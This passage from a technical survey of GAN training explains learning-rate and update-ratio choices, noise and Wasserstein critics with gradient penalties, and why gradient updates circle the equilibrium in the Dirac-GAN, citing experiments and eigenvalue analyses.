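| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 36.9 | 0.0001 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, LSUN | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 57.5 | 0.00005 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 24.8 | 0.0001 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 0.0001 | 20.5 |

Using separate learning rates for the discriminator and generator gave a better FID in every comparison, though only slightly for DCGAN on CIFAR-10. With a single rate, all DCGAN runs on CelebA and LSUN eventually diverged. For WGAN-GP, the original code took five critic steps per generator step, while the new rule took one critic step with a learning rate three times as high. The two methods had similar training times on CIFAR-10, about 700 and 800 minutes.

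These results do not confirm the theorem, which requires the generator to be the slow player. In all the DCGAN rows, the generator's learning rate is 5 to 50 times the discriminator's. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate does not translate directly into how much one network disturbs the other, so a generator with a higher rate might still disturb the discriminator little. That may be true, but then the rates alone do not show which network is slower. The comparison also favours the new rule, because a search over two rates includes equal rates as a special case.

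### Update ratios from 1000:1 to 1:1000

Cao, So and colleagues (May 2026) varied the update ratio over a much wider range in *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs*. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) approximates the solution of a differential equation. Its residual at any point is the amount by which its output fails to satisfy the equation, which is zero for an exact solution. In the adversarial version, the PINN is the generator, its residuals at a set of points are the generated samples, and the real data consist of the single value 0.

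Cao and colleagues point out that GAN training often works very well even when the residuals start far from 0. According to the divergence account, it should fail, because the two supports do not overlap and an optimal discriminator would give no useful gradient. Cao and colleagues attribute the success to the discriminator not being optimal.

Researchers used an existing method called DEQGAN to solve the Laplace equation, which describes steady heat flow among other things, on a square. They varied the ratio of generator steps to discriminator steps from 1,000:1 to 1:1,000. The final training and validation errors were both high at the two extremes and lower in between.

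To find out why, they tracked a number that indicates whether the discriminator's push makes the residuals smaller. Let r be the list of residuals, γ the push that the discriminator gives each of them, and K a matrix that describes how a weight update made for one point changes the residuals at the others. The sum of the squared residuals, divided by 2, then changes at the rate

S = rᵀKγ

Negative values of S mean that the solution is improving.

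| Generator steps : discriminator steps | Behaviour of S during training |
|---|---|
| 1000 : 1 | Almost always positive, between 100 and 1,000 |
| 100 : 1 | Positive 6.6% of the time, at most 76 |
| 10 : 1 | Positive 0.75% of the time, at most 1.8 |
| 1 : 1 | Positive 2.2% of the time, at most 323 |
| 1 : 10 and 1 : 100 | Swings repeatedly between positive and negative |
| 1 : 1000 | Falls to about zero after roughly 200 steps |

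The last row matches the vanishing gradient that Arjovsky and Bottou described. At 1000:1, the discriminator is so far behind the generator that its gradient makes the solution worse. Cao and colleagues found that training also fails between the best ratios and 1:1000, where the gradient keeps changing direction but does not vanish.

The best ratio was ten generator steps per discriminator step, whereas the Wasserstein GAN uses five discriminator steps per generator step. The learning rates may explain part of this difference. DEQGAN's tuned settings for the Laplace equation give the discriminator a rate of 0.088 and the generator 0.012, so each discriminator step has a larger effect.

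The number of steps each network takes before switching matters as well as the ratio. Cao and colleagues compared switching after every step (1:1) with switching after every 20 steps (20:20). With DEQGAN, S was mostly negative at 1:1 but quickly went to zero at 20:20, because the discriminator got too far ahead within a single block of 20 steps. A least-squares GAN (LSGAN), which replaces the logarithms with squared errors, trained well at 20:20 for about 1,700 iterations on another Laplace problem, and then its errors jumped. On the Klein–Gordon equation, which describes waves, a standard GAN did better at 20:20 than at 1:1.

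In this setting, there is clear evidence that training the discriminator too little or too much between generator updates is harmful, but the best values may not carry over to images. The target here is one known number, so the generator cannot drop modes, and the discriminator only has to judge one-dimensional inputs.

### Choosing the number of steps during training

The best number of steps changes during training, so Cao and colleagues proposed a procedure called rollback. The discriminator takes up to 20 steps, and the algorithm keeps the version with the lowest S. The generator then takes up to 20 steps, and the algorithm keeps the version with the smallest residuals. The table shows validation errors for three GAN losses on two equations, with and without rollback.

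| Loss | Laplace | Laplace, rollback | Klein–Gordon | Klein–Gordon, rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| LSGAN | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| WGAN-GP | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Rollback helped in five of the six cases but made WGAN-GP worse on the Laplace equation. Cao and colleagues suggest that the gradient penalty already constrains the critic. Rollback took about ten times as long. On the Laplace equation, for example, the standard GAN needed 3.3 hours with rollback and 0.27 without it. Part of the gain could therefore come from the extra steps, but rollback also beat fixed 20:20 training in all three cases where they compared the two. The method relies on knowing that every residual should be 0, and image generation has no such target for individual samples.

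Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding When to Switch*, developed a rule that needs no such target. They treat the decision to stop training the discriminator as a statistical test. The hypothesis is that the total variation distance between real and generated data is at most some level a, and the discriminator trains until the evidence against this is strong enough. After each discriminator step, the algorithm draws new pairs of a real sample x and a generated sample y, and computes for each pair

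4 · D(x) · (1 − D(y)) / (1 + a)²

If the hypothesis is true, the average of this number is at most 1 for any discriminator. With a = 0.2, a discriminator that outputs 1/2 on both samples gives 0.69, which is evidence for the hypothesis. One that outputs 0.9 on the real sample and 0.1 on the generated one gives 2.25, which is evidence against it. The algorithm averages each value with 1 to soften extremes, then multiplies the results together. Training switches to the generator when the running product reaches a threshold, such as 20 for an error rate of 5 percent, or when the discriminator reaches a maximum number of steps. The algorithm then uses a reverse test to decide when the generator has reduced the separation enough for discriminator training to resume.

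The logarithm of the number above, averaged over pairs, is V + 2 log 2 − 2 log(1 + a). The rule therefore amounts to training the discriminator until its objective V, measured on new samples, is clearly above a set level, and stopping before V rises much further. With a = 0.2, that level is about −1.02. V is −1.39 for a discriminator that cannot distinguish real samples from generated ones and 0 for a perfect one.

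Kim and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best fixed ratio under several GAN losses, on both multimodal synthetic data and image benchmarks. The rule's statistical guarantee limits how often its test classifies the two distributions as far apart when they are close, but does not ensure that the two networks converge.

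## Adding noise or using the Wasserstein distance

Rules for switching between training the two networks keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the generator, but they do not remove the cause of the vanishing gradient. Arjovsky and Bottou wanted a fully trained discriminator to be useful to the generator, so they proposed adding noise to the samples before the discriminator compares them. They also suggested the Wasserstein distance as a better measure of how far apart two distributions are. Later in 2017, they and Chintala made that distance the training objective of the Wasserstein GAN.

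### What noise does to the generator's gradient

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, to every real and generated sample. Theorem 3.1 shows that the noisy data have a density even if the clean data lie on a thin surface. At a point x, this density is the average of P_ε(x − y) over all real samples y, where P_ε is the density of the noise. Since P_ε is positive everywhere, so is the average. The same holds for the generated samples, so no discriminator can separate the two perfectly.

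Theorem 3.2 describes the gradient that the original loss then passes to the generator. It has one term that pulls a generated sample towards real points and one that pushes it away from other generated points, and nearby points count most in both. The theorem gives the two terms separate weights, but for Gaussian noise they combine into a simpler form. Let m_r(x) be the average of the real points, each weighted by P_ε(x − y), and let m_g(x) be the same average for the generated points. The push on a sample x is

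D*(x) · (m_r(x) − m_g(x)) / σ²

The sample therefore moves in the direction from the centre of its generated neighbours to the centre of its real neighbours. If the two distributions agree around x, the centres coincide and the push is zero. This push is the score difference from the analysis of the two generator losses, except that the densities now always exist.

### Training the generator through noisy samples

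Arjovsky and Bottou warned against training the discriminator on noisy samples while computing the generator's gradient at its clean outputs. The clean outputs form a set with zero volume, so noisy samples land on it with probability zero, and scoring that set wrongly does not increase the discriminator's loss. The generator could then raise its scores through meaningless changes to its outputs, known as adversarial examples. They recommended also adding noise to the generator's samples during its update. With an optimal discriminator, the generator's gradient is then exactly that of 2·JSD between the noisy real and generated distributions.

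The parallel segments from the earlier example, placed 1 apart, show how much this matters. The vertical positions cancel out of the optimal discriminator, leaving two Gaussians with centres 1 apart. The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to the horizontal position of the generator's segment.

| σ | Gradient at clean samples | Gradient averaged over noisy samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
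| 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.00009 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00004 |

At σ = 0.2, the generator has a usable gradient only if it trains through noisy samples. At σ = 0.1, the gap is ten standard deviations wide, and the gradient has practically vanished in both columns. Too much noise also weakens the gradient, because the two blurred distributions are then nearly the same.

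### How much noise to add

Theorem 3.3 connects the noisy distributions to the clean ones. Let V be the variance of the noise, which is the average of its squared length, and let C be the diameter of a ball that contains all the noisy samples. The Wasserstein distance W between the clean distributions then satisfies

W(P_r, P_g) ≤ 2·√V + 2C·√JSD

where the JSD is that of the noisy distributions. The proof goes from the clean data to the noisy data, from there to the noisy generated samples, and back to the clean generated ones. Moving each point by its own noise costs at most √V on average, which covers the first and last steps. In the middle step, only the probability by which the two noisy distributions differ has to move, and it moves at most C. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds that probability by 2·√JSD. Gaussian noise has no bounded range, so the theorem needs a clipped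 version of it.

The bound suggests training the discriminator to optimality on noisy samples, letting the generator lower the JSD, and gradually reducing the noise. Arjovsky and Bottou expected this procedure to end worries about how long to train the discriminator, but did not test it.

For images, the bound is loose. W never exceeds C, so the bound gives no information once the JSD reaches 1/4, where the second term alone equals C. Colour images of 64 by 64 pixels with values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube with diagonal 111. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value makes √V about 11, so the bound on W is at least 22 even if the noisy distributions are identical.

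Noise also hides detail. In principle it doesn't change the optimum, because two distributions that are identical after adding Gaussian noise were identical before. But suppose the data consist of two points 0.2σ apart and the generator puts all its samples halfway between them. The JSD of the noisy distributions is only about 6 × 10⁻⁶, so correcting this error would barely reduce the generator's loss. Arjovsky and colleagues described a similar problem in image models trained by maximum likelihood, where the best noise level was around 0.1 per pixel value and made the samples blurry.

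Lin and colleagues described the dilemma of choosing σ in April 2026. In theory, any positive σ makes the two supports overlap, but if σ is small, the region between the surfaces holds so little probability that a discriminator can still form a sharp boundary there. A larger σ makes the model learn a noisy distribution. The best value depends on the discriminator's capacity and on the distance between the surfaces, which changes as the generator learns.

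### The Wasserstein distance between parallel segments

A transport plan specifies how much probability to move from each place in one distribution to each place in the other. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance moved under any plan. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated it with the parallel segments, with the data at horizontal position 0 and the generator at θ. Every point has to move at least |θ|, and moving each one straight across achieves this minimum, so W = |θ|. The JSD, by contrast, is log 2 for every nonzero θ.

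The slope of |θ| is 1 or −1, so gradient descent on W moves the generator's segment towards the data from any distance. Theorem 1 of the paper shows more generally that if the generator's output changes continuously with its weights, so does W, and that for ordinary feedforward networks W is also differentiable almost everywhere. Neither statement holds for the JSD or the KL divergences.

### From the distance to a critic

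Finding the cheapest plan directly is intractable for images, so the Wasserstein GAN relies on a second formula for the same distance, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual:

W(P_r, P_g) = maximum over f of E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

Here f ranges over all 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at two points never differ by more than the distance between those points. Every such f gives a lower bound on W, because under any transport plan the difference between the averages of f is the average of f(x) − f(y) over the matched pairs, which cannot exceed the average distance between them. By the theorem, the best f reaches W exactly. For the segments with θ above 0, the best f is minus the horizontal coordinate. It averages 0 on the data and −θ on the generated samples, and it rises towards the data with slope 1 everywhere.

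The critic is a network that approximates f. It outputs an unrestricted number, not a probability, and the generator trains to raise the critic's score on generated samples. When f is optimal, the generator's gradient equals the gradient of W.

The critic's useful gradients come more from the Lipschitz condition than from the choice of distance. Zhou and colleagues showed that the dual formula still gives the Wasserstein distance W if the condition applies only to pairs of one real and one generated point. If the real and generated data lie on two segments at distance 1, an optimal critic f can then be 1 on the real data and 0 on the generated samples, with no constraint on its values elsewhere. This f gives the correct distance, but its gradient gives no information about where the real data lie. With the full Lipschitz condition, the gradient at each generated sample points towards some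 real sample. Zhou and colleagues proved that the same holds for a broad family of other losses, including the logarithmic GAN loss on raw scores, if training penalizes the critic's Lipschitz constant.

### Weight clipping and the first experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the condition by clipping every critic weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. This limits the critic's slope to some constant K that depends on its architecture, so the critic estimates the Wasserstein distance multiplied by an unknown K. They called clipping a "clearly terrible" way to enforce the constraint. If the range is wide, the weights take a long time to reach its limits, and if it is narrow, gradients can vanish in a critic with many layers. They kept clipping because it was simple and already worked well.

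They trained on 64 by 64 pixel images of bedrooms and compared their method with a GAN that used the non-saturating loss.

| Generator | Non-saturating GAN | Wasserstein GAN |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Good samples | Good samples |
| DCGAN without batch normalization, fewer weights | Failed to learn | Produced samples |
| Four fully connected layers | Poor samples, strong mode collapse | Better samples, below DCGAN quality |

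*Wasserstein GAN* reports no mode collapse in any Wasserstein run. It argues that collapse comes from optimizing the generator against a fixed discriminator, and that this cannot happen if the critic is optimal at every step. But its experiments gave the critic only a few steps per generator update, so the argument does not strictly apply to them.

The Wasserstein GAN's critic loss fell as the samples improved, which made it useful for monitoring training. The standard GAN's estimate of the JSD stayed constant or rose, and was often close to log 2, even as its samples improved. Training the Wasserstein GAN was still sometimes unstable when the learning rate was high or the critic used an optimizer with momentum, such as Adam.

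### The gradient penalty

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, traced many remaining failures to weight clipping. On toy datasets, they trained clipped critics to optimality to distinguish real data from a fixed distribution made by adding Gaussian noise to that data. The critics learned very simple functions that missed much of the data's shape, and clipping pushed their weights to the extremes of the allowed range. In a 12-layer critic, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three clipping ranges they tried.

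Their replacement, WGAN-GP, uses a property of the optimal critic. If the cheapest plan matches a generated point with a real one, the critic's gradient along the straight line between them has length 1 and points to the real one. The critic's loss therefore gets an extra term:

λ · E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

The point x̂ is chosen at random on the line between a real and a generated sample, and λ is 10. The penalty is called one-centred because it pushes the gradient's length towards 1 from both sides.

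The optimal matching is unknown, so the method draws its pairs at random, and the property is not guaranteed to hold on most of the lines it uses. Zhao adds that the penalty constrains the critic only locally, at sampled points, whereas the dual formula requires the critic to be Lipschitz over the whole space.

To test robustness, Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 random architectures on small ImageNet photographs, each with both WGAN-GP and a standard GAN. For each method, they counted how many architectures exceeded various Inception scores, which measure image quality and variety (higher is better).

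| Score to exceed | Successes with standard GAN (of 200) | Successes with WGAN-GP (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 192 | 200 |
| 3.0 | 111 | 198 |
| 5.0 | 42 | 189 |
| 7.0 | 6 | 109 |
| 9.0 | 0 | 0 |

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" compared four methods on bedroom images, with one fixed group of settings for each method. Only WGAN-GP trained every architecture, including generators and critics with 101 layers. The set of architectures was designed to show where WGAN-GP succeeds.

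WGAN-GP improved stability more than sample quality. With the same architecture, its samples were about as good as a standard GAN's, and it trained more slowly than DCGAN in wall-clock time. Its stability made larger networks usable, and one reached an Inception score of 7.86 on CIFAR-10 without labels, compared with 7.72 for the best earlier model.

### Whether trained critics measure the distance

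The critic's loss is supposed to estimate the Wasserstein distance, but the estimate can be far off. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained large critics on only 1,000 handwritten digits, the gap between the loss on training images and the loss on new images grew, which suggests that the critics had memorized their training data.

Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, tested critics on pairs of distributions for which the optimal critic and W are known. To build each pair, they chose a 1-Lipschitz function u made of many cone-shaped funnels, then moved samples from a starting distribution downhill along straight lines where u falls as fast as the 1-Lipschitz condition allows. The function u is then the optimal critic between the original and the moved samples, and the average distance moved is exactly W. They built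 such pairs in high dimensions, including the space of 64 by 64 pixel face images, and used them to test popular ways to train critics, including the gradient penalty. None of these methods computed W accurately in high dimensions, but many gave a meaningful approximation of the optimal critic's gradient, which matters more for training because the generator uses only the gradient.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, argued that an accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance would make the images worse. Training compares small batches, and a batch of real images is not the closest batch to the data. Suppose the data are the three corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and the batch contains a single point. The average distance to the data is 0.667 from a corner but 0.577 from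 the centre, which is not a data point. For images, such central points are blurry averages, because the distance compares images pixel by pixel.

They found this effect on standard image datasets. Cluster centres had a lower batch distance than real images, and critics that estimated the batch distance more accurately led to worse samples. They attribute WGAN-GP's success to well-chosen settings and to its limit on the critic's slope, which also helps other GAN losses. They cite a large comparison from 2017 in which standard GANs with tuned settings performed about as well.

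The generator may not follow even a good critic. *Trust the Critics* (2021) measured how generated samples move during training and found that standard generators do not move them in the optimal transport directions. It therefore drops the generator and moves the samples directly along the gradients of a series of critics.

Even an exact critic would not make training easy. Zhao notes that the Wasserstein distance does not make the problem convex or rule out mode collapse. If a generator outputs θ² and all the data lie at 1, W is |θ² − 1|, which is not convex in θ. The distance also doesn't describe how the generator's and critic's gradient steps interact. When the generator's segment reaches the data, the objective is 0 for every critic, so the critic's slope stays the same and can push the generator past the solution. Gradient steps in a Wasserstein GAN can therefore circle the equilibrium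 without reaching it.

### Small steps along a path

Lin and colleagues proposed a third way to keep the gradient alive, which is to give the generator a smaller task. Their starting point is a path between noise and data. For a real image x and a noise sample z, the point at time t is

x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·z

In an adversarial flow model, the generator takes a point at time s and moves it to an earlier time t, and the discriminator compares the results with real points at time t. "Adversarial Flow Models" argues that vanishing gradients should ease as the step from s to t gets shorter. But training becomes less stable, and the objective breaks down when the step reaches zero.

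Their continuous version avoids this by having the generator predict a velocity, the direction and speed in which x_t moves as t changes. For one pair of x and z, the real velocity is z − x. The discriminator D assigns a number to each position and time, and the score of a velocity v is the rate at which this number changes for a point that moves with v:

score = (∂D/∂x) · v + ∂D/∂t

Training pushes the score towards +1 for real velocities and −1 for generated ones, while the generator's updates push the score of its own velocities towards +1.

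At any given point and time, this score is linear in v. If it differs between two velocities, it has the same non-zero slope at every velocity, including the generated one. The perfect discriminator of Theorem 2.1, by contrast, is flat around generated samples. The gradient that reaches the generator is the slope of the score multiplied by 2·(score − 1), a factor of −4 if the discriminator is optimal and the score is −1.

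Many pairs of x and z pass through the same point, so the real velocities there vary, and an optimal discriminator usually cannot reach exactly +1 and −1. The conclusion still holds. In one dimension, suppose the real velocities have variance 1 and the generator's prediction differs from their average by δ. If the discriminator can choose its slope freely at each point, the best slope is 2δ/(2 + δ²).

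| Error δ | Gradient passed to the generator |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.08 |

For large errors, the gradient falls in proportion to 1/δ, far more slowly than the gradient of the original GAN loss falls as two Gaussians move apart. The calculation is idealized because a real discriminator's slopes all come from one network and depend on each other.

Lin and colleagues trained these models without gradient penalties or augmentation of the discriminator's inputs. Training a pretrained image generator called SiT this way for 10 more epochs on ImageNet lowered its FID from 8.26 to 3.63, while the same amount of extra training with its original loss gave 8.64. With guidance, a technique that steers samples towards their class, the best FID fell from 2.06 to 1.53. Doubling the discriminator steps per generator step from 16 to 32 raised the FID only from 3.63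 to 3.68, but training with 8 steps diverged.

These results fit the analysis but test it only weakly, because a pretrained generator starts close to the data. A smaller model trained from scratch also learned, but more slowly than with the usual loss for such models.

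## Why gradient updates circle the equilibrium

Noise and the Wasserstein distance give the generator a usable gradient when the real and generated distributions do not overlap. Training can still fail to settle, because every step by one network changes the other's gradient. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) isolated this problem in a GAN with two parameters.

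### The Dirac-GAN

In the Dirac-GAN, every real sample is the number 0 and every generated sample is the number θ. (A Dirac distribution puts all its probability on one point.) The discriminator gives a sample x the raw score ψ·x, so its only parameter is the slope ψ. The objective is

L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0)

The discriminator maximizes L and the generator minimizes it. L is the original GAN objective when f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), and the Wasserstein objective without the limit on the critic's slope when f(t) = t. A high score here marks a sample as generated, the reverse of the earlier formulas. A linear discriminator is sufficient here because the highest value of L over all slopes still gives the JSD, up to constants.

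The derivative of L is f′(ψθ)·ψ with respect to θ and f′(ψθ)·θ with respect to ψ. If both players take infinitely small steps at once, they move at the rates

dθ/dt = −f′(ψθ) · ψ

dψ/dt = f′(ψθ) · θ

Since f′ is never zero, both rates are zero only at θ = ψ = 0, the game's only equilibrium. There, the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat.

The squared distance from the equilibrium, θ² + ψ², changes at the rate 2θ·dθ/dt + 2ψ·dψ/dt. Substituting for dθ/dt and dψ/dt gives −2f′θψ + 2f′ψθ = 0, so the distance never changes and the pair moves around a circle. The choice of f affects only how fast it moves.

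For example, let f(t) = t and start with the generated point at θ = 1 and a flat discriminator. The slope ψ rises, and the generated point moves left. When the point reaches the data at 0, the slope is at its steepest, so the generator's gradient is strongest when the generator is correct. The discriminator's gradient is zero there, so nothing flattens the slope and the point overshoots. The slope then falls, reaching zero when the point is at −1, and the same motion starts in the other direction.

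Giving the players different learning rates stretches the circle into an ellipse. Mescheder and colleagues also tried the two time-scale update rule on this game and saw no sign of convergence.

### The same game with finite steps

With f(t) = t and step size h, simultaneous gradient descent is

θ(new) = θ − hψ

ψ(new) = ψ + hθ

Squaring the new θ and ψ and adding them gives a new squared distance of (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²). At h = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005. The pair is 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as it started after 100 steps, and 145 times as far after 1,000. One lap takes about 63 steps and widens the orbit by 37 percent. At h = 0.01 a lap widens it by only 3 percent, but no step size makes the orbit shrink. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the distance also keeps growing for other choices of f.

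In alternating descent, the generator uses the discriminator's new slope:

ψ(new) = ψ + hθ

θ(new) = θ − hψ(new)

These updates leave θ² + ψ² + hθψ unchanged, so the pair stays on an ellipse that is almost a circle. Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with h = 0.1, its distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026 indefinitely. Taking n discriminator steps per generator step does not make the updates converge, because they still cycle when h√n is below 2 and spiral outwards when it is above 2.

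### How eigenvalues decide local convergence

Close to an equilibrium, the players' rates of change are nearly linear in their distance from it. A matrix called the Jacobian holds the coefficients: each entry is the derivative of one player's rate with respect to one parameter. For the Dirac-GAN at (0, 0), its rows are

(0, −f′(0)) and (f′(0), 0)

The eigenvalues λ of the Dirac-GAN's Jacobian at equilibrium solve λ² = −f′(0)², so they are ±f′(0)i. The real part of an eigenvalue is the rate at which a small displacement from equilibrium grows or, if negative, shrinks, and the imaginary part is the speed at which it rotates. Because these eigenvalues are purely imaginary, small displacements rotate around the equilibrium without growing or shrinking.

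A simultaneous step of size h multiplies a displacement by 1 + hλ. For λ = −a + bi, the squared size of this factor is (1 − ha)² + h²b². The displacement shrinks if the factor is below 1, which requires

h < 2a/(a² + b²)

If a is zero, no positive step size meets the condition. If a is positive but small compared with b, only tiny steps meet it. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, pointed out that the largest allowed step shrinks roughly as the inverse square of b/a, and that the updates converge very slowly even when the step is small enough.

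Ordinary minimization doesn't have this problem because its Jacobian is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. Small enough steps near a well-curved minimum therefore always converge. In a GAN, one network minimizes the shared objective while the other maximizes it, which breaks the symmetry and allows rotation. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) applies the eigenvalue test to a recent GAN design.

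When the real part is exactly zero, the eigenvalues do not determine whether infinitely small steps converge. In the Dirac-GAN, for example, the non-saturating loss has the same eigenvalues, ±f′(0)i, but with the logarithmic f the distance to the equilibrium slowly falls. Mescheder and colleagues proved that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. By their formula it is about √(8/t), so reaching a distance of 0.01 takes 80,000 units of time, or more than 6,000 laps. With simultaneous steps of a fixed size, the distance does not shrink to zero, because each step also pushes the pair outwards. To a first approximation, the two effects balance at a distance of √(2h), which is 0.45 for h = 0.1.

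### Local stability when the supports match

Nagarajan and Kolter had proved in 2017 that GAN training does converge near some equilibria. Their theorem has four conditions:

- At the equilibrium, the generator's distribution equals the data distribution, and the discriminator's raw score is 0 on all the data.
- f′(0) is not zero and f″(0) is negative. For the original GAN objective these are 1/2 and −1/4.
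- Changing the weights of either network either leads to another such equilibrium or produces a difference that shows up in the second derivatives of certain functions.
- Every generator close to the equilibrium has the same support as the data.

Under these conditions, the distance to the equilibrium, or to a connected set of equivalent equilibria, shrinks exponentially if training starts close enough and the steps are small enough.

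The proof splits the Jacobian into blocks. The block that describes how the generator's gradient responds to its own weights is zero, because a discriminator that scores everything 0 gives every generator the same loss. All the damping therefore comes from the discriminator's block, 2f″(0)·K, where K measures how strongly the discriminator's weights affect its scores on real samples. If K is positive definite, the discriminator loses any unjustified slope, and the coupling between the networks passes this damping on to the generator.

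Nagarajan and Kolter illustrate the result with data spread evenly between −1 and 1, a generator az whose noise z has the same distribution, and a discriminator wx². At the equilibrium, a = 1 and w = 0. For the original objective, the eigenvalues are −0.05 ± 0.33i, so training spirals inwards. For the Wasserstein objective, f″ is zero, so there is no damping and the eigenvalues are ±0.67i. The paper's plots also show the GAN converging and the Wasserstein GAN orbiting the equilibrium.

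The Dirac-GAN has no damping for a different reason. The only real sample is 0, and its score ψ·0 is 0 whatever the slope, so K is zero. The fourth condition also fails, because any movement of the generated point changes the support of the generated distribution. With images, the discriminator can likewise slope in directions that lead off the data surface. Such a slope does not change the scores of real images, so training on them does not flatten it. Mescheder and colleagues offered this as a new explanation for GAN instability.

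The problem can also arise with a nonlinear discriminator, but whether it does depends on which functions the discriminator can represent. If the discriminator is ψe^x instead of ψx, the score of the real sample is ψ, so it now changes with the weight. The Dirac-GAN then converges locally with the original objective.

### Nearly thin data and eigenvalues near the imaginary axis

Suppose the real and generated points are each spread into a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, centred at 0 and θ. Both distributions now have densities, and the linear discriminator has some damping. Mescheder and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for this game, which is also the Dirac-GAN with noise added to every sample:

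λ = f″(0)σ² ± √(f″(0)²σ⁴ − f′(0)²)

The table applies this to the original GAN objective. Its last column gives the number of simultaneous steps needed to halve the distance to the equilibrium at the best step size.

| σ | Eigenvalues | Largest step that converges | Steps to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 ± 0.43i | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | −0.0025 ± 0.50i | 0.02 | 55,000 |
| 0.01 | −0.000025 ± 0.50i | 0.0002 | 550 million |

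Local convergence holds in every row, but for narrow data it is of no practical use.

In 2017, Mescheder and colleagues trained a GAN on eight Gaussian clusters arranged on a circle of radius 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The generator and the discriminator each had four hidden layers of 16 units. Over 20,000 simultaneous gradient steps, the generator jumped from cluster to cluster without settling. Near the equilibrium, most eigenvalues of the Jacobian were very close to the imaginary axis.

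Consensus optimization counters this circling by adding the squared length of both networks' combined gradient to each network's loss. With this extra term, training converged smoothly on the eight clusters. In the Dirac-GAN, the term changes the eigenvalues from ±f′(0)i to −γf′(0)² ± f′(0)i, where γ is its weight. However, it also pulls both networks toward any point where the gradients are small, which can create false stopping points in deep networks.

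### R1 on the Dirac-GAN

A zero-centred gradient penalty supplies the missing damping directly. The R1 penalty is

R1 = (γ/2) · E[‖∇D(x)‖²]

where the average runs over real samples and D is the raw score. R2 is the same penalty on generated samples. In 2017, Roth and colleagues had derived a weighted combination of the two as a cheap approximation to adding noise. Mescheder and colleagues dropped the weights and showed that either penalty is enough on its own.

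The gradient of ψx is ψ everywhere, so in the Dirac-GAN both penalties equal γψ²/2. The discriminator subtracts this from its objective, and its rate becomes

dψ/dt = f′(ψθ) · θ − γψ

The new term acts like friction on the slope. The second row of the Jacobian at the equilibrium changes to (f′(0), −γ), and the eigenvalues now solve λ² + γλ + f′(0)² = 0:

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

The real part is negative for every positive γ. The pair spirals inwards when γ is below 2|f′(0)| and stops rotating at that value. Above it, one eigenvalue moves back towards zero as γ increases.

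The table repeats the earlier run with f(t) = t, simultaneous steps of 0.1, and a starting point of θ = 1 and ψ = 0.

| γ | Eigenvalues | Factor per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±i | 1.005 | 1.64 |
| 0.05 | −0.025 ± 1.00i | 1.002 | 1.30 |
| 1 | −0.5 ± 0.87i | 0.954 | 0.008 |
| 2 | −1 (twice) | 0.900 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | −0.10 and −9.90 | 0.990 | 0.37 |

With γ = 1, the distance falls to less than a hundredth of its starting value, and alternating steps bring it to 0.004. If the penalty is too weak, the updates don't converge, because for γ up to 2 the step size has to be smaller than γ. A stronger penalty can keep the discriminator so flat that the generator hardly moves. Above a γ of about 20, the discriminator's own steps overshoot and the updates diverge.

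Mescheder and colleagues extended the result to general GANs. With R1 or R2, simultaneous and alternating descent both converge when they start near the equilibrium, even if the data and the generator's outputs lie on thin surfaces. The penalty adds a second damping term to the discriminator's block, and this term does not vanish when the discriminator's slope points off the data surface, so Nagarajan and Kolter's condition that the supports match is unnecessary.

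The theorem is local, so it applies only when training starts close enough to the equilibrium. The learning rate must also be small enough, and the theorem gives no bound on either. It assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator at equilibrium is 0 in a neighbourhood of the data, and that the discriminator can detect any departure of the generator from the data. It also uses exact gradients, which leaves out the noise from random batches. Mescheder and colleagues left finite samples and generators that cannot match the data to future work.

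### Which methods converge

Mescheder and colleagues compared nine training methods by whether they always converge when started near the equilibrium. DRAGAN in the table, like WGAN-GP, uses a gradient penalty that pushes the discriminator's slope toward a nonzero value.

| Method | Both distributions have densities | General case, including thin supports |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | Yes | No |
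| Wasserstein GAN | No | No |
| WGAN-GP | No | No |
| DRAGAN | Yes | No |
| Noise on the samples | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimization | Yes | Yes |
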